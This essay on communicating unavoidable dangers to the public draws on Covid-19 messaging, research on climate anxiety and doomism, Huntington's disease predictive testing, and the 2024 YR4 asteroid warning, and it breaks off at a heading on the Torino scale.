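In May 2020, as England began to leave lockdown, the government replaced "Stay Home" with "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives", which came close to a warning without instructions. David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, told the Inquiry that the new slogan "provokes fear and anxiety, but with no clear call to action". Wales declined to adopt it, and Scotland asked the UK government not to run it there. Hallett recommended that future messages explain the risk, the strategy for dealing with it and the changes in behaviour the strategy requires. Governments can still explain their strategy when they have nothing to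 ask of households.

"Stay Home" was so clear that some people obeyed it even when they needed medical care. In polling, 94% of the public had seen and understood it. The slogan continued "Protect the NHS", and Simon Stevens, who ran the health service in England, feared that people with cancer or heart disease would delay getting help. On 25 April 2020, a month into lockdown, the NHS started a campaign to tell them to come in. Amanda Provis told the Inquiry that her mother had been too afraid of catching the virus to go to hospital. Her mother died the next day.

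The Treasury found a milder version of the same problem in the building trade. The rules allowed building work to continue, but 56% of construction workers were not working by May 2020. Some were surely idle because their sites had closed or run short of materials, and the figure includes both them and those who thought they had to stay at home. The government published the exceptions on its website on the first day of lockdown, but hardly mentioned them at its press conferences that month.

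## Climate warnings, anxiety and the belief that it is too late

People who cut their carbon emissions don't noticeably lower their own risk from climate change, whereas people who stayed at home in April 2020 lowered their own chance of catching Covid-19 that same week. Scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. Someone who avoids emitting ten tonnes a year for fifty years therefore prevents less than a quarter of a billionth of a degree of warming. Eight billion people share that benefit, which is too small for any of them to feel. Governments acting together, however, can decide whether the world warms by two degrees or by three.

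Climate change is like nuclear war in these respects, but households can protect themselves from some of its effects by moving off a floodplain or buying an air conditioner, if they have the money. The damage also increases gradually. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly as much warming as the one before, so there is no date after which cutting emissions stops being useful. People who say "it's too late" seldom specify what it is too late for. It may well be too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, a level that the global average temperature for 2024 exceeded, but it is not too late to stop at 2°C instead of 3°C.

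Much public advice has nevertheless been about what individuals can do. Environmental agencies promote personal carbon footprint calculators, which the oil company BP first developed and promoted. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, an experiment that compared many ways of encouraging climate action, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. The British Psychological Society (BPS) points instead to governments and corporations, and cites a *Guardian* investigation that linked twenty fossil fuel companies to a third of all greenhouse gas emissions. That figure somewhat overstates the companies' responsibility because it includes emissions from the fuel their customers burned, but governments could still regulate twenty companies much more easily than billions of individuals.

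### How many young people think humanity is doomed

For *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings about it had a bad effect on their daily lives.

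| What respondents said | All ten countries | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future is frightening | 75.5% | Philippines, 92% | Finland, 56% |
| Governments are betraying me or future generations | 58.5% | Brazil, 77% | Finland, 46% |
| Climate change makes me feel powerless | 56.0% | France, 68% | Nigeria, 43% |
| Humanity is doomed | 55.7% | India, 74% | Nigeria, 42% |
| I am hesitant to have children | 39.1% | Brazil, 48% | Nigeria, 23% |

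It is alarming that more than half of the young respondents agreed that humanity is doomed, but some of them probably didn't mean it literally. Fewer reported despair (44%), and 31% said climate change made them feel optimistic. They could answer only yes, no or "prefer not to say", and people tend to agree with statements in that format. The question about betrayal covered "my government" and "other governments" together, so a Finnish respondent who was satisfied with their own government could have been thinking of another.

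Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but took no part in the analysis. The researchers concluded that governments' failure to act was adding to young people's distress. Respondents who felt betrayed by governments reported more disruption to their daily lives (a correlation of 0.25), but so did those who felt reassured (0.21). People who give high ratings to everything would produce this pattern, so the survey is weak evidence that better government would reduce their distress. It is better evidence that many young people lack institutional efficacy, since only 31% agreed that governments could be trusted on climate change.

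Later surveys have also found widespread worry about climate change. *Hope and Fear*, a 2026 study of older adolescents in Northern California, cites a 2023 survey of young American adults in which 85% were worried and 38% said their feelings interfered with daily life. Among adults of about 30 in a long-running study around Bristol, 41% were very concerned in 2021–22 and another 48% were somewhat concerned.

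### Worry and impairment

Worry about climate change and climate anxiety are different, but a 2026 review, *climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, found that definitions of worry, concern, distress and anxiety were inconsistent and overlapped. The psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia drew the clearest distinction, which is based on impairment. According to *Adolescents’ impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy*, they counted trouble sleeping or concentrating, nightmares and crying as cognitive-emotional impairment. Functional impairment means that concern about the climate interferes with schoolwork, a job or having fun with friends.

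By this standard, a student who feels gloomy on the bus after reading about a heatwave is worried, while one who stops handing in essays because she can't see the point of a degree is impaired. Hickman and colleagues asked whether feelings about climate change affected daily life, but said they could not tell how severe the effects were. The 45% who reported an effect therefore probably include both worried and impaired people.

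Gago, Sargisson and Milfont (2024) pooled 25 studies in *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* and found that people with more climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.30. This doesn't establish that worry makes people ill, because people who are already depressed may worry more about everything, including the climate.

Testing whether climate concern harms mental health requires knowing how people were doing beforehand. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used data on 5,146 people from a Bristol study that has followed its participants since before birth. It examined whether their concern about climate change predicted depression, anxiety and wellbeing one to two years later. After adjusting for earlier mental health, personality, income and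 family background, it found little evidence that concern worsened mental health. The study measured only concern, so it can't rule out harm from anxiety severe enough to keep people awake.

Most people can apparently be very concerned about a large danger for a year or two without becoming ill, which is moderately good news for anyone who has to issue a warning. Clara Kühner, a psychologist at the University of Leipzig, told Dunne (*What is 'climate anxiety'?*, 2025) that climate anxiety is a normal reaction to a real threat and not a disease to cure, but that people who lose sleep over it or can't function need professional support.

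### Whether anxious people do more

On average, people who are more anxious about the environment do more to help it. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior* (2026), a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 34,206 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between the anxiety and the behaviour. With a correlation of this size, about 58% of the more anxious half of people would also be in the half that does more for the environment, compared with 42% of the less anxious half.

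The correlation was higher for public action such as campaigning (0.36) than for private action such as saving energy (0.22). It also varied widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the true figure for a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups the more anxious people may do less.

Kühner and her colleagues pooled 94 studies with about 170,000 people in 27 countries. Dunne reports that people in these studies who were anxious about climate change had lower wellbeing, but saved more energy, took part in more activism and supported climate policy more. Fifty-six of the studies came from Europe and one from Africa, so the result may not hold in the places where climate change does the most damage.

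Neither meta-analysis can show that anxiety makes people act. Activism could make people anxious, for example by exposing them to more news about failed harvests. A love of nature could also lead people both to worry and to campaign. Nearly nine in ten of the results in the 2026 meta-analysis came from surveys that questioned people only once, and such surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

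The questionnaires may also inflate the correlation. One widely used climate anxiety scale includes questions about behaviour. When *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* analysed the parts of the scale separately for American students, the behaviour questions predicted climate action, while those about distress and impairment predicted little or none of it. Much of the correlation for these students therefore came from comparing two self-reports of climate action.

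### What a gloomy message did in 63 countries

An experiment can show cause because the researchers decide who sees a frightening message. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One deliberately gloomy message told people that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought and warned of "what terrors are possible" within a young adult's lifetime.

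All participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and more public transport. They also said whether they would share a social media post about eating less meat and dairy. The last task, which took more effort, was to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. For each page a participant finished, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to a maximum of eight. Participants could stop at any time without penalty. They finished 5.2 pages on average, and about half finished all eight.

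The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other message. The largest increase in belief was 2.3%, from making climate change feel close to home. The largest increase in support for climate policy was 2.6%, from writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. No intervention raised the number of trees planted, and the gloomy message lowered it.

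Gloom may not be the reason people planted fewer trees after the gloomy message. The letter to a child also reduced planting, and so did an invitation to work together with one's compatriots, which was not gloomy. All three exercises were among those that took longest, so people may have had less time left for a dull task at the end of a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other messages appeared to increase planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that reminders of catastrophe can make planting a few trees seem futile. That would be a reasonable judgement, and the experiment did not offer participants a petition or any other collective action to take instead.

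The gloomy message did clearer harm among people who already doubted climate change, reducing their support for climate policy. This agrees with earlier research at Berkeley, in which frightening messages made people who saw the world as fair and stable more inclined to deny global warming (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). A warning is less likely to backfire when much of the audience already accepts the danger than when many still find it far-fetched.

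### Good news and complacency

Hopeful messages can have drawbacks too. Carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, for the first time in 40 years, and Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of this kind would encourage people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more able to make a difference.

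Rogers's protection motivation theory explains this well enough. The message made the threat seem smaller without making the remedy seem any more effective. Hopeful messages don't necessarily make people complacent, though. One of the eleven in the 63-country experiment described how people had solved problems by acting together, such as the damage to the ozone layer, and how protests in the American Midwest had led five state governors to plan a network of electric car chargers. This raised support for climate policy among people who already had at least a modest belief in climate change. Unlike a message that a danger is shrinking, which gives people a reason to relax, an account of how others reduced a danger shows them that a remedy exists.

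A message that cites past successes to show that it is not too late can mislead people if those problems were easier to solve. Replacing coal, oil and gas is much harder than protecting the ozone layer, which required a handful of companies to replace one family of chemicals.

### Fatalism and action

In *Unstoppable climate change*, Mayer and Smith (2019) examined two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it, while those who saw it as a danger were more likely. A frightening article can encourage both worry and fatalism, although they were associated with opposite responses in these surveys.

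Undark's opinion piece *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study that distinguished two kinds of pessimism. People with "constructive doubt" agreed, for example, that most people are unwilling to act, while people with "fatalistic doubt" agreed that humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Constructive doubt was associated with more willingness to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, as was constructive hope, the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion. Fatalistic doubt and the false hope that nature will solve the problem by itself were associated with less willingness.

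I would be careful about applying this to people who think humanity has left it too late. Someone who says you can't fight Mother Nature may well think warming is natural, which is closer to denial than despair. Someone who calls climate change unstoppable could be expressing either. If these surveys mix the two groups, some of the inaction that looks like despair is really disbelief. The pandemic experiment by Hayes and Clerk avoids this problem because they changed how fatalistic the participants were.

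### The argument about "doomism"

Climate scientists and writers have argued for years over whether frightening coverage does more harm than good. According to Troy et al. (2025) in *Can you picture it*, some researchers warn that constant frightening messages make climate change look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others think that playing down the threat would give people a false sense of security.

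The climate scientist Michael Mann argues that "doomism", the belief that catastrophe is now unavoidable, leads to the same inaction as denial and suits the fossil fuel industry just as well. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie uses the survey by Hickman and colleagues to argue that people should stop telling the young they have no future.

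Defenders of frightening climate messages reply that the facts are frightening and that frightened people often act. Some add that attacking doomers does harm, because it pushes journalists to attach a reassuring line about clean energy to every piece of bad news, as if the shift to clean energy were inevitable. Governments could still slow or reverse that shift. Undark's writer also thinks that threatening messages strongly motivate certain kinds of pessimist.

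I think Mann and Ritchie are right to object to the claim that nothing can be done about climate change, which is false and is associated with doing less, and that their opponents are right to defend reports of how bad things could get. The gloomy message in the 63-country experiment did not lower average support for climate policy, and pessimistic news motivated people more than optimistic news did in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. An article can report that the ice sheets are in serious trouble without claiming that emissions no longer matter.

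Much of the dispute is also about how many people have given up, and the evidence on that is poor. In the survey by Hickman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said that humanity was doomed, but the researchers did not ask what respondents were doing about climate change. Many activists would have given the same answer, so the figure does not show how many people have stopped trying.

People who believe it is too late to act on climate change are mistaken about the facts, so a writer can correct them truthfully. But if nobody knows how to stop a danger, it may really be too late, and a hopeful ending might be false reassurance. The most a writer could honestly do is report whatever chance experts think remains.

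### Whether activism relieves distress

Caroline Hickman, who led the ten-country survey, disagrees with the common advice to treat climate anxiety by taking climate action. "Thinking the way to cure eco-anxiety is eco-action isn't right," she said, according to AlterNet's *Climate inaction leaves majority of young people believing humanity is 'doomed'* (2021). She also warned adults against telling young people that it was up to them to save the planet, since only decisive government action could do that.

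Studies of whether taking action goes with better mental health have produced a muddle.

| Study | Who took part | What went with taking action |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues, 2022 | 284 American adults aged 18 to 35 | A weaker link between climate anxiety and depression among those who acted collectively |
| Thomson and Roach, 2023 | 327 Canadian adults | Less distress with individual action, more with collective action |
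| Major-Smith and colleagues, 2025 | 5,146 British adults aged about 30 | No clear difference from individual action |
| *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, 2026 | Young adults, more and less active | More worry, stronger belief in their own and the group's efficacy, and worse mental health |

*Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat* reviews the American study, and *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* reports the Canadian one. Neither paper, nor *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, can show whether activism causes distress or distressed people become activists.

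*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (November 2026) provides better evidence because it followed people for a year. It compared British environmental activists and volunteers aged 16 to 35 with a group from the general population, 241 people in total. At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing but more distress about climate change. Six months later, their wellbeing, hope, sense of connection to other people and climate distress had all risen relative to the comparison group. By twelve months, their climate distress had fallen below its starting level, and their wellbeing was still higher than the comparison group's.

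This suggests that activism can make people both more upset about the problem and happier in general, and that the upset may pass. But the participants had put themselves in the activist group and were already active when the study began, so the study does not show what happens when an anxious person joins a campaign for the first time. People who burn out may also stop answering surveys, though the researchers weighted the data to correct for dropouts.

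A campaign that promises its members relief from fear may therefore not deliver it, at least in the first months. The company of other people seems to be a more dependable benefit. In journals and group discussions, the British activists and volunteers described solidarity and a connection to nature. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, a 2024 study, found that patients wanted to keep acting on climate change but at a level they could manage. Some cut back. The researchers saw this as a way for very committed people to keep going, but they also worried that therapy could teach patients to avoid discomfort by doing nothing.

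## Huntington's disease and the right to know what one cannot change

People who fear climate change can at least work for a better outcome, but nobody can do anything about having inherited Huntington's disease. It usually begins in middle age, gradually takes away control of the body, speech and thinking, leaves people dependent on others for years and then kills them. Each child of a parent with the disease has a one-in-two chance of developing it.

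Clinics have offered a predictive test for Huntington's disease to healthy people at risk since 1986. The early version compared genetic markers in blood from many relatives, and usually gave a person a probability of at least 96% of either having or not having the mutation. Since 1993 laboratories have been able to look for the mutation itself. Doctors have had no treatment that slows the disease in all that time, so use of the test has shown how people respond to bad news that they can't act on through treatment.

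### How many people wanted to know

Far more people at risk of Huntington's disease said they would take the predictive test before it existed than took it once it was available, according to *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a research plan for a similar test in bone disease. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* estimates that between 17.4% and 24% have taken it. Nobody who had said they did not want the test later took it, so a "no" predicted behaviour far better than a "yes". A poll in which most people say they would want to hear about a coming catastrophe has the same weakness, because answering yes commits them to nothing.

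*Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* reports that people who decline the predictive test give reasons such as fear of a bad result, worry about the effect on their children and a decision not to know. Those who take the test mostly want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. The psychologist Nancy Wexler, who directed the testing programme at Columbia University, met more than 100 people at risk and their relatives. In *The Tiresias complex* (1992), she describes how some parents felt that a good parent ought to take the test, and were "immensely relieved" when a counsellor suggested storing a DNA sample and waiting a few years instead.

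Some people also refused the early test because it gave only odds. Wexler predicted that an exact test would remove this excuse and leave them with only "the preference not to know", which she thought was an unpopular position. The exact test came a year later, but most people at risk still have not taken it. Some had reasons other than avoiding the news. Wexler also warned that people who tested positive for an inherited disease might lose their insurance or jobs.

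### What the news did to people who asked for it

Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. All had counselling before and after the test. The researchers measured distress, depression and wellbeing beforehand, and again after 7 to 10 days, six months and twelve months.

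| What the test did to the person's risk | People | Change since before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered it | 58 | Less distress at every follow-up |
| Raised it | 37 | No significant change at any follow-up, but distress and depression drifted down slightly over the year |
| Left it as it was | 40 | Lower wellbeing at every follow-up |

After a year, the people with bad news were less depressed and had higher wellbeing than the people who had learned nothing.

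Whether a person got good or bad news depended on which copy of the gene a parent happened to pass on, so comparing those two groups is almost as good as an experiment. But the people whose risk stayed the same may have differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with the test. With only 37 people who got bad news, the study could easily have missed a moderate amount of harm.

Some people may also have stayed calm because they did not quite believe the result. At Johns Hopkins University, people whose test had put their risk at 96% or higher later rated it close to 50% again. They told the researchers that the test was wrong, or that God or science would save them. This looks like defensive avoidance, but Wexler was sympathetic to it, calling denial and hope "the twin mainstays of survival in impossible circumstances".

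A few people came to serious harm. For *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide, suicide attempts, or psychiatric hospitalization*, Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999) sent questionnaires to testing centres, which reported on 4,527 people. Of these, 44 (0.97%) had what the researchers called a catastrophic event: five killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 were admitted to hospital for psychiatric reasons. People with a recent psychiatric history or no job were at greater risk.

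All five people who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, which itself raises the risk of suicide. In England, Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased*, estimated that the odds of suicide were about nine times as high for people with Huntington's as for people without it. But the disease can't explain all the catastrophic events in the survey. Thirteen people without symptoms had one in the first year after the test, and 11 of them had received bad news. If the result had made no difference, one would expect about half of them to have received bad news.

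The danger was small for most people. Even if only 1,500 of the 4,527 had received bad news, 11 events would be a rate of less than one in a hundred. The count is probably too low, because clinics can't report what happened to people who stopped responding to them.

The biggest limitation is that everyone in these studies had asked for the test. Many had presumably judged that they could cope, and the participants had professional help. Nobody knows how the majority who declined would have reacted to the same news.

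### Where treatment stands

A treatment may be close. Surgeons deliver AMT-130, a gene therapy from the company uniQure, into the brain in a single operation. It is meant to lower production of the protein thought to damage brain cells. In September 2025 the company announced that the therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years, according to BioSpace's *UniQure 'Exceeds Expectations' in Much-Anticipated 3-Year Huntington's Readout*.

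That result came from 12 people on the high dose. The company compared them with similar people in a separate observational study, not with a placebo group. Two months later, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told uniQure that these data were not an adequate basis for an application, according to BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington's gene therapy after FDA reverses course*. The FDA reversed that position in June 2026.

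The newest figures are harder to interpret. uniQure (2026) reported that the high dose slowed the disease by 80% at three years, now among 15 people, but by only 44% at four years, among 12. If the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a four-year difference at least that large about one time in seven. The company attributes the smaller effect to the comparison group, in which more than half the data were missing by the fourth year, and says the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. That may be right, but the company would have reason to offer the same explanation if the benefit were wearing off.

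The FDA aims to decide by 1 May 2027 whether to approve the gene therapy AMT-130, and uniQure is preparing a trial of about 200 people, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. As of December 2026, no approved treatment slows Huntington's disease. If the FDA approves AMT-130, the genetic test could help people get treatment early. But the first trial enrolled people who already had early-stage disease, so it doesn't show what the therapy would do for someone with the mutation and no symptoms.

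### The argument for silence

Wexler took her title from the blind prophet in Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, who knows a terrible truth and doesn't want to tell it: "It is but sorrow to be wise when wisdom profits not." An official who knows of a danger that no household can reduce could use this line to argue for keeping quiet. The official could say that information is valuable only because it helps people act, and that since no action helps against this danger, telling people would distress them and do no good.

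The argument is inconsistent because it counts the distress that information causes directly but not any direct benefit. If bad news can hurt people who do nothing about it, an end to uncertainty can also help them. Wiggins and colleagues found some sign of this, since people who learned they would probably get the disease were doing better a year later than those who had learned nothing.

Being unable to reduce a danger does not mean that no action helps, since people may still have good reason to live differently because of it. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes research by Decruyenaere and colleagues on what people with the Huntington's mutation decided about having children. More than half chose to have children with the help of genetic tests on the embryo or fetus, and 35% chose to have no more. Both choices could spare a child the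 disease, though neither improved the parent's own health.

### What knowledge is worth when it cannot lower the danger

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better people can expect to do if they learn it before choosing. Suppose a woman of forty can either save for old age or spend the money now, and a danger she can't influence may kill her before she retires. The numbers in the table stand for how well her life goes overall.

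| | She lives to old age | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Saves for old age | 100 | 20 |
| Spends now | 70 | 60 |

If her chance of dying early is 10%, saving is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 and spending is worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69, so she should save. If someone could tell her for certain whether she will die early, she would save in the 90% of cases where she learns that she will live and spend in the other 10%. That is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, so perfect knowledge is worth 96 − 92 = 4 to her, although it does nothing to keep her alive.

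She gains only in the one case in ten when the news is bad and she gets 60 instead of 20. Leaving aside any relief from good news, she'd do better not to ask if the distress would outweigh that gain of 40.

The best choice changes from saving to spending once the chance of dying early, *p*, rises above three-sevenths, or about 43%, where the two plans are equally good (100 − 80*p* = 70 − 10*p*). At 50%, the risk for the child of a parent with Huntington's, spending has an expected value of 65 and saving 60, and knowing for certain would add 15 to the better plan's value.

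At those odds she is already spending, so bad news would not change her plans, and the whole gain from testing comes from good news. Wexler heard something similar from testing centres. People who did not have the gene felt freer to change their lives, while people who had it tended not to make the changes they had planned. Both groups changed less than they had expected. When counsellors asked whether a decision to marry, change jobs or stay in school depended on the result, it usually did not. Many people at risk who decline the test may have realised this.

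Life planning is also a weaker reason for warning the public than it first appears, because a warning gives people a probability and not perfect knowledge. If the woman thought her risk was 1% and a government scientist convinces her that it is 10%, she should still save, so the warning doesn't help her with this choice. If the true figure is 50%, the warning gets her to spend, and she gains 5. But if the true figure is 10% and an alarmist convinces her that it is 50%, she gives up a plan worth 92 for one worth 69. She loses 23, more than four times what she gained from the accurate warning. A real household can adjust by degrees, for instance by saving a little less, so even a warning of a modest risk may be of some use, but the example still shows why the number has to be right.

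### Who answers for the danger

The argument for silence is strongest when nobody is responsible for the danger, as with Huntington's disease. But governments decide how many nuclear weapons to build and how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence, and an authority that says nothing about these dangers also protects itself from criticism. Even if citizens cannot use the knowledge to protect themselves at home, they have a reason to know what risks others are taking with their lives, because they can vote and campaign.

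Consent leads to a similar conclusion. Wexler wanted "truly informed consent" to be the principle behind every testing programme, and people can't consent to a risk that nobody has told them about. Warning people is not the same as asking for their consent, and millions of people will never agree unanimously to any risk. A government could warn everyone and then proceed as planned, but the public could at least object.

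Silence also makes it harder to discover that the official was wrong to think nothing would help. The research that may lead to the first treatment for Huntington's depended on people who knew the disease was in their families. They gave blood for the early tests, and uniQure drew the 1,337 people in its high-dose comparison group from volunteers who had let researchers track their decline. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* says "the HD community rallied" when the FDA seemed to reject the company's data. Within months the agency had accepted the data. The campaign may not have been the reason, but families could not have campaigned without knowing about the disease.

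The prediction of distress is the strongest part of the argument, though silence would not spare everyone that distress. People at risk of Huntington's who haven't taken the test often suffer anxiety and depression, partly because they don't know what will happen to them. People who already half suspect a danger are in much the same position, and official silence may make them imagine something worse.

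### The right not to know

Wexler held that people have a right to genetic information about themselves and also a right not to know it. "Information should not be foisted on someone without permission", she wrote. Testing centres have procedures to protect both rights. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* describes a Dutch programme in which adults who asked for the test first saw a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist. They returned about four weeks later, and those who still wanted the test gave blood. Roughly four weeks after that, the geneticist gave them the result in person, and they then saw the psychologist again.

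Exclusion testing lets prospective parents learn about a fetus's risk without learning more about their own. The laboratory checks only whether the fetus has inherited the relevant stretch of chromosome from the grandparent with the disease or from the healthy one. If it came from the healthy grandparent, the fetus is almost certainly safe, but if it came from the other, the fetus has the same one-in-two risk as the parent. Couples must be prepared for the second result, because they would then have to decide whether to end a pregnancy that has an even chance of being healthy.

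The right to know and the right not to know can still conflict within a family. If a young woman whose grandfather had Huntington's learns that she carries the mutation, her result also reveals that her parent on that side carries it, even if that parent did not want to find out.

A national broadcast has none of these safeguards. Patients can decline a test, but they can't avoid hearing about a broadcast that everyone at work is discussing. Wexler describes the wife of a newly diagnosed man who saw a television programme about the disease and "cried for a year afterwards". Broadcasts also reach children, whereas the Dutch programme accepted only adults, and Wexler thought that revealing a child's result violated the child's privacy. A government with an urgent warning can't wait, as a clinic can, until children are old enough to choose whether to hear it.

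A public warning is also more like the news that a parent has Huntington's than like a test result, because it comes to people who didn't ask for it and leaves them with a risk instead of an answer. Wexler found that people whose parents had just received the diagnosis were intensely uncomfortable and thought almost anything would be better than uncertainty. A test could end their uncertainty, but no test can tell people whether there will be a nuclear war. The encouraging results for people in Canada who received bad news may therefore not apply to the public, who would be more like the people who learned nothing and felt worse.

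So the right not to know deserves weight, particularly when most people at risk of Huntington's have chosen not to be tested. But a person who declines a test leaves others free to take it, while a government that stays silent to spare people who would rather not know also withholds the information from everyone who wants it. Silence also lets the government avoid judgement for its own part in the danger. Respect for people who don't want to know should shape how a government warns the public rather than stop it from doing so. The government could announce the main fact once, without pictures of the dead, and put the detailed estimates and scenarios where people have to look for them. It could also tell schools and doctors a day ahead, so that they are ready for children's questions.

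## The asteroid 2024 YR4 and warnings backed by an institutional plan

In January 2025 the world's space agencies warned the public that an asteroid about 60 metres wide, called 2024 YR4, had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was far too small to threaten humanity, but it could have wrecked a city, and households could not yet do anything about the danger. The agencies had agreed years before on who would give such a warning and when.

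### From discovery to the all-clear

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It was already moving away and fading, so astronomers had until about April to measure its path before losing sight of it until 2028. Centres at NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), and a third in Italy called NEODyS, calculated the odds separately. They first put the chance of impact at about 0.05%, according to Borzych (2025) in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA.

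An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth usually falls as observations come in, but 2024 YR4's kept rising. By 27 January all three centres agreed that it had passed 1%. Above that level, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observatories and analysts, has to issue a warning about any asteroid more than 10 metres wide. On 29 January it issued its first warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and listed the regions in the asteroid's possible path, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

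| Date | Chance of impact, by NASA's calculation |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Moonlight stopped all observations for about a week in mid-February. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked just after they resumed, and the agency's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes that peak as the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8%. On 24 February IAWN gave the all-clear.

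*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The observations confirmed that it will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years. They also ruled out a collision with the Moon in 2032, which had been given a 4.3% chance, higher than any estimate for the Earth impact.

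### Why the odds rose before they collapsed

Astronomers can't measure an asteroid's path exactly, so they work out all the orbits that fit the observations. For any future date, these orbits put the asteroid somewhere in a long, thin zone. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along the zone, the chance of impact is roughly the share of the zone covered by the Earth, which is 12,756 km wide.

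| Length of the zone | Is the Earth inside it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 425,000 km | Yes | 3% |
| 130,000 km | Yes | 10% |
| 130,000 km | No | 0% |

Each night's observations shorten the zone where the asteroid could pass. As long as the Earth is still inside the zone, it takes up a larger share of it, so the chance of impact rises. Once the zone no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Real calculations give more weight to the middle of the zone, and the Earth's gravity makes it a somewhat bigger target, but the pattern is the same. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this pattern well understood.

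The rise from 1.3% to 2.3% to 3.1% did not mean that 5% was likely to come next. A correctly calculated probability is already based on everything known, so new observations should not raise or lower it on average. If the chance is 1% and the next observations will cut the zone of possible paths in half, the new figure will be 2% if the Earth is in the remaining half and zero if it isn't, which still averages 1%. Of a hundred asteroids that reach 1%, about fifty would drop out at the first halving, 25 would get as far as 4%, and one would hit. The public mostly hears about the asteroids whose probability keeps rising.

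NASA's analysts had anticipated that the odds might rise before they fell. On 22 January, with the odds still around half a percent, Paul Chodas of NASA's asteroid centre told colleagues that they might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". A week later, IAWN wrote in its public notice that the chance might be "a couple tens of percent" by April, but would more likely be back below 1%. Journalists still repeatedly asked why the number kept changing, according to Borzych. But when it did change, nobody had to explain away an earlier promise, as Boris Johnson did after talking of a more normal Christmas in 2020.

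A 1% threshold also means that about 99 of every 100 warnings will end in an all-clear, if the calculations are right. Warnings may soon become much more common, because new telescopes should find roughly ten times as many near-Earth asteroids. People could stop listening, because after five all-clears the warnings may feel like mistakes, even though, unlike the Hawaii missile alert, they weren't.

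### The Torino scale

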